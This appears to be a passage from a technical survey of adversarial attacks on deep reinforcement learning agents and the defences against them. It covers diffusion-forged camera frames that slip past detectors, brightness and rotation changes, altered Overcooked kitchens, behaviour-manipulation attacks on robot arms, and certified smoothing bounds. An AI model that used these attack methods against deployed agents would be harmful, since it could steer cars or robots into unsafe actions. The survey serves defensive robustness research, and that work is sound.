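Some of the high scores are weak evidence of robustness. The PPO lander scored up to 1.47 under attack with no defence, because it had barely learned to land and the perturbations happened to help. The PPO driver scored exactly 1.000 in every combination of attack and defence. That would happen if it took the same actions whatever it observed, like the three-lane car that always drives fast.

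The attacks in *RoAd-RL* are also mild compared with those in the 2328-attacker tests. None of them involves planning ahead, and they all target the agent's network without accounting for the defence. An attacker who knew that the agent averages three observations could push all three in the same direction. Adversarial training and defences with guarantees are on the benchmark's list of future additions, so it may later provide the missing direct comparison.

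## Which attacks do proactive defences leave out?

A proactive objective gives no guarantee about attackers outside its stated set, so it can miss whole categories of attack, as reactive training does when nobody generates them. Most of these methods use N(s) as the set, which assumes that the attacker makes only small changes to each coordinate, changes only what the agent sees, and wants the agent to earn little reward. Gradual attacks like those in GRAD's training satisfy all three assumptions, so N(s) already includes them. Hostile opponents in games violate the second, because they act in the environment itself.

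### Images that change their meaning

Proactive defences leave out attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, because N(s) excludes such changes at every budget these defences use. For example, removing a pedestrian on a crossing from a car's camera image requires a change of this kind. An attacker with a budget of 15/255 can cover the image in visible noise but can't remove the pedestrian.

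SHIFT, a diffusion-based attack that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, makes changes of this second kind. It takes an image generator trained on real frames of the task and steers it towards frames that lead the agent into bad actions. One version, SHIFT-O, stays close to the real scene and changes a detail, such as the pedestrian. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the agent a false but consistent sequence of frames, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

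The table gives each agent's lowest average return under the two versions, each run at two attack frequencies. AirSim is a driving simulator, and Doom is a first-person shooter. CAR-DQN is a newer method related to SA-Reg and WocaR that focuses on the largest errors in the agent's value estimates. DP-DQN and DMBP are the diffusion defences described earlier.

| Defence | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
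|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 21 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 40.3 |
| None | −21 | 1.2 | −354 | 6.2 |
| SA-Reg | −21 | 19.4 | −375 | 3.7 |
| WocaR | −21 | 20.2 | −310 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −21 | 10.2 | −336 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −21 | 7.4 | −303 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −20.6 | 14.6 | −302 | 6.2 |

Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT cuts the returns of every defended agent by more than half in Pong, Doom, AirSim, BankHeist and RoadRunner. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, no defended agent kept more than a third of the normal score, but in Freeway, the SA-Reg and WocaR agents kept 57% and 59%. These percentages are relative to the undefended agent's normal score, because the paper doesn't give one for each defended agent.

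SHIFT-O did much less harm when it acted on only a quarter of the steps. In Doom, four of the five defended agents still scored between 61 and 66. SHIFT-I stayed strong at the lower frequency, but it keeps showing invented frames between attacks to keep the sequence consistent, so the agent never sees the real screen, even on the steps not counted as attacks.

By some measures, these images are closer to the true frames than the ones the defences were built for. On structural similarity, where 1 means identical, SHIFT-O's Freeway frames scored 0.999 and frames under a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 scored 0.997. Two detectors that look for unusual jumps between frames missed both versions of SHIFT, though they also missed two of the three bounded attacks at 1/255. Sun and colleagues' measure of realism is less convincing, since SHIFT adjusts its images to do well on the same detector that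 later scores them.

The attacker still changes only the observation and still wants a low return, but the false frame lies far outside the assumed perturbation set N(s). The diffusion defences instead fail because a street without a pedestrian already looks normal.

Sun and colleagues describe three aims for an attack on images: changing the meaning of the scene, fitting what the agent has already seen, and staying close to the true scene. They know of no attack, including SHIFT, that achieves all three. SHIFT-O can make an object vanish abruptly, which an agent with a good memory might notice. SHIFT-I drifts so far from the true scene that one true observation would expose the attack.

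### Blur, brightness and rotation

An image can fall outside N(s) without a generator. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) changed the brightness and contrast of Atari screens, blurred them, rotated them by a few degrees, shifted them by a pixel or two, and added compression artefacts. None of these changes uses knowledge of the agent. In BankHeist, the agent scored 2 points under a rotation of 1.4 degrees and 15 under a perturbation computed for that agent. In JamesBond, the scores were 45 under the brightness change and 285 under the computed perturbation. In Riverraid, compression artefacts did less harm than the computed perturbation.

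The comparison slightly overstates how harmful the natural changes are relative to the computed attack. The computed attack looks for the smallest change that makes the agent pick a different action, rather than the most harmful one, and the strength of each natural change varied from game to game.

These changes look mild to a person but are very large by the measure that defines N(s), so the perturbation set is again too narrow to include them. In Pong, Korkmaz multiplied each pixel's brightness by 1.7 and added 40. This raises a pixel value of 100 to 210, a change of 110 levels, while the usual budget allows a change of one. Shifting the picture by a single pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of the ball white.

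Korkmaz also concluded that agents trained with the "certified" defences of the time were less robust to such changes than ordinary agents. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats this as evidence that certified adversarial training limits generalisation. When Sun and colleagues tried the same kinds of change in 2025, the result was more mixed:

| Change | Pong: ordinary DQN | Pong: SA-Reg | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: ordinary DQN | Freeway: SA-Reg | Freeway: DMBP |
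|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-Reg mostly failed in Pong, as Korkmaz would predict, but it did worse than the ordinary agent in only two of the eight comparisons, both in Freeway. It did better in five, though sometimes by only a point or two. It is safer to conclude that training for N(s) gives agents little protection against these changes than that it generally makes them do worse under such changes.

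DMBP coped with all of these changes. A shifted or dimmed Pong screen still shows the ball in the same place relative to the paddles, so a model of normal frames can recover the information the agent needs. For larger changes (a 3-degree rotation or a two-pixel shift), Sun and colleagues first trained the diffusion model further on randomly rotated and shifted frames. The agent then scored 20 with the rotation and 18.8 with the shift. Sun and colleagues also dispute Korkmaz's description of the changes as imperceptible, since a person can easily see a 3-degree tilt.

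### Changes to the world itself

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies an attack in which the agent still sees everything correctly. In the game Overcooked, one agent controls two cooks who make and deliver onion soup. The attacker acts only before the game starts, and may make up to three small changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter, all of which could arise in normal play.

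The assumption about the channel fails here. N(s) describes false observations of an unchanged world, and this attacker changes the world and leaves the observations true. Wang and Liu used RADIAL to represent existing defences and compared it with two kinds of further training. "Varied starts" means training from the beginning on a mixture of normal and altered kitchens. Boosted adversarial training (BAT) is their own method. The scores are averages over the six kitchen layouts:

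| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random changes alone lowered the ordinary agent's score by nearly 90%, so most of the weakness has little to do with a clever attacker. The agent had rarely encountered an onion on those counters and hadn't learned how to act near one. RADIAL helped slightly but lowered the normal score by a third. Its perturbation budget was 1/255, and an extra onion changes the agent's input by much more than that.

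BAT is reactive. It computes harmful starting arrangements for the trained agent, adds some random ones, and retrains the agent on all of these and the normal kitchen. Using reinforcement learning straight away may fail, because an agent that earns no reward in the altered kitchens has nothing to learn from. BAT therefore first uses supervised learning to teach the agent to act in an altered kitchen roughly as it would in the normal one, and then trains it with reinforcement learning.

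Generating attacks was the better remedy for this gap. BAT even scored 12% higher in the normal kitchen than an ordinary agent that had received extra training. But this evidence comes from only one game, and the chosen changes in the test came from the same attack method used in BAT's training, so nobody knows how BAT would do if an attacker moved a pot or blocked a corridor.

### Attackers who want something other than low reward

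An attacker might want a self-driving car to pass a particular shop, or to slow down at one crossing and cause a jam. The passenger may still arrive safely and nearly on time, so the car loses little reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024; accepted at ICLR 2026) tested defences against such attackers on a simulated robot arm. The attacker's goal was the opposite of the arm's own task, such as closing a window that the arm had learned to open.

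The main attack learns from recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants and needs no access to the agent's network. With 20 recorded episodes, it did about as well overall as attacks that knew the attacker's exact reward function. All attacks stayed inside N(s), with a budget of 0.3 on rescaled readings, which is twice the largest budget usually used for simulated robots.

The table gives the reward earned on the attacker's task under the strongest of six attacks, so lower is better. The last column averages all ten tasks.

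| Training | Close window | Close drawer | Open tap | Pull handle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4505 | 4760 | 3031 | 4268 | 3229 |
| ATLA | 4270 | 4858 | 4383 | 532 | 2849 |
| PA-ATLA | 4041 | 4868 | 2358 | 512 | 2453 |
| RAD-PPO | 4261 | 4588 | 4254 | 1086 | 2349 |
| WocaR | 575 | 4867 | 3012 | 33 | 1687 |
| SA-Reg | 485 | 4 | 1763 | 10 | 765 |
| Time-discounted penalty | 482 | 4860 | 1942 | 7 | 1282 |

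These tests violate only the defences' assumption about the attacker's aim, and the effect differs greatly between defences. ATLA and PA-ATLA had trained against attackers that try to lower reward. RAD-PPO, the regret method of Belaire and colleagues, is proactive but measures harm as lost reward, and it did little better than PA-ATLA. This test of RAD-PPO is independent, but it uses new tasks and a different kind of attack, so it doesn't check the original scores.

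SA-Reg did best because it penalises every change of action, whether or not the change lowers reward. This is an advantage when the attacker's aim is unknown, because an attacker who can't change the agent's actions can't make it do anything in particular. It had looked like a flaw when the aim was known.

Yamabe and colleagues back this up with a bound. Let G be the attacker's gain, meaning the extra reward that the attacker's task earns because of the attack, and let R be the largest reward it can earn in one step. Let Kₜ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack at step t. The bound is

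(G / (√2 R))² ≤ [1/(1 − γ)] × Σ γᵗ Kₜ.

It holds for any goal the attacker may have, so the defender doesn't need to guess which one. The factor γᵗ gives early steps more weight because an early wrong action affects everything that follows.

As printed, the formula appears to be too strong. Suppose an attack gives the agent a 1% chance at every step of entering a state where the attacker receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.99, the attacker gains about 50 in total, but the formula allows only about 14. The formula holds if G is multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns the total into a weighted average per step. This correction weakens the guarantee but doesn't affect the argument for protecting early steps.

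Their defence, time-discounted robust training, is SA-Reg with the penalty at step t multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the penalty's weight falls to 37% after 100 steps and 5% after 300, which leaves the agent freer to act later in the episode. In all ten tasks, agents trained this way earned higher returns without an attack than agents trained with SA-Reg. Yamabe and colleagues report an average improvement of 28%, but two tasks with gains of over 80% account for much of this, and the median gain is about 13%.

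The time-discounted agent and SA-Reg were comparably robust in nine tasks, but not in the drawer task, although the paper describes them as comparable overall. In the drawer task, the attacker scored 4860 against the time-discounted agent, slightly more than against the undefended agent, and almost nothing against SA-Reg. SA-Reg gave up performance on its own task for this robustness, with a return of 2156 compared with 4237 for the time-discounted agent. The time-discounted penalty is also better suited to defending against attackers who care most about early steps. An attacker who only wants to decide where a car parks at the end would attack late, when the penalty is weakest.

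### What a certificate guarantees

A test gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while a certificate proves an upper bound on the loss that any attacker in a stated set can cause. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no certificate, and most of the proactive methods above don't have one for the whole episode either.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, compute a guaranteed minimum for a measure of return that penalises risk:

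(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β below zero.

Here R is the return of an episode and E is the average over episodes. If an agent earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, its average return is 5, but with β = −0.4 this measure is about 1.7. The closer β is to zero, the closer the measure is to the average. Earlier certificates of this type covered only the average, which can be high even when there is a small chance of a disastrously low return.

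The certificate applies to a "smoothed" agent, which adds random noise to each observation before acting on it. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the agent receives much the same mixture of inputs with or without the attack, and its behaviour can't differ much. For noise with standard deviation σ and a total attack of size ε, the two mixtures differ by a total variation distance of at most

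2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The method then finds the worst average that any mixture within this distance could produce, using a few thousand or more simulated episodes without an attack.

The set is not the N(s) of earlier sections. N(s) gives the attacker a fresh budget for every coordinate at every step, whereas this certificate limits the total over the whole episode:

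(Σₜ ‖δₜ‖ₚᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε,

where δₜ is the change at step t and p is any finite number from 1 upwards. In the experiments p was 1 or 2, and ε was at most 1 in the spacecraft-landing task. An attacker who changes eight readings by 0.05 for 200 steps has a total of 2 for p = 2. A budget of 0.05 per reading is at the low end of what ATLA and SA-Reg face in tests, and it is already outside the certified set.

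The guarantee weakens quickly as attacks grow. In the landing task, σ was 0.05. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the agent averages 0.9 without an attack, and β is close to zero. The total variation bound then guarantees an average of 0.52 at ε = 0.05, 0.22 at ε = 0.1, and nothing at ε = 0.2. Li and colleagues use a sharper measure of distance for p = 2, but it can't help much at ε = 0.2, because an attack four times as large as σ leaves little overlap between the two mixtures. More noise would extend the guarantee to larger attacks, but the agent would then have to act on worse information even when nobody attacks.

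Slack also comes from the set of mixtures in the calculation, which is larger than the set a real attacker could produce. The simulated episodes give only an estimate, so the method also subtracts a safety margin that makes the result valid with 99% probability. With 10,000 episodes, the margin is about 1.6% of the range of the quantity being averaged.

The derivation assumes that the attacker acts only at the first step. To support this, Li and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that reduces attacks spread over an episode to attacks that use the whole budget at the start. A user should still check that the theorem covers their case. Li and colleagues report no returns under actual attacks, so the distance between the guaranteed minimum and the real worst case is unknown.

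Cautious training raised the guaranteed minimum up to a point. In the landing task, the minimum rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A machine-repair task suggests that this is because a cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly false reading of its wear changes the decision less often. An overly cautious agent repairs it so early that the cost outweighs this benefit.

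A certificate of this kind would not have applied to the altered kitchens. A guaranteed return also does not rule out manipulation, because a car can earn nearly its full reward on a route someone else chose.

### Widening the set

One argument for proactive training is that its perturbation set, N(s), is at least known, so anyone can check whether it includes a one-pixel shift and add the shift if it doesn't. With reactive training, it is hard to tell which attacks an agent resists, even within the budget. Rotation would be a good addition to N(s) because a single number, the angle, describes the whole set of rotations. DMBP's retrained diffusion model shows that such additions can work, though DMBP is a separate filter with no proactive objective.

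A wider set of attacks, like a larger budget, makes the agent more cautious, which can reduce its reward. In the three-lane car example, suppose the road is usually clear, and that driving fast on a clear road earns 10 while driving slowly earns 7. If the set includes attacks that delete an obstacle from the report, a report of a clear road no longer rules out an obstacle in any lane. The maximin choice is then to drive slowly, so on every clear road the car earns 30% less than it would by driving fast.

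Whether driving slowly is worth it depends on how often the attack happens and how bad a crash is. Let q be the share of "clear" reports that hide an obstacle in the car's own lane. Driving fast earns 10 − 10q points on average and driving slowly earns 7 − q, so driving slowly is better only if q is above a third. If a crash scores −1000 instead of 0, driving slowly is better once q exceeds about 0.3%.

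The measured performance losses are consistent with this, although they come from N(s) at fixed budgets, not from wider sets. RADIAL lost a third of its score in the kitchens and gained little against the attack that mattered there. SA-Reg, which applies a uniform penalty, earned a lower return than the time-discounted version in every robot-arm task.

Some sets are also hard to write down. Sun and colleagues define a realistic image as one close to a state that the agent could reach under some policy, but checking this exactly takes too much computation, so they approximate it with a neural network. The bounds used by RADIAL and WocaR don't apply to such a set. Even with a perfect bound, a policy that relies on one camera couldn't detect a false street that looks real and fits everything the car has seen. It could only trust the image or always slow down. A second sensor that the attacker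 can't reach would give the car a way to tell the false street from the real one.
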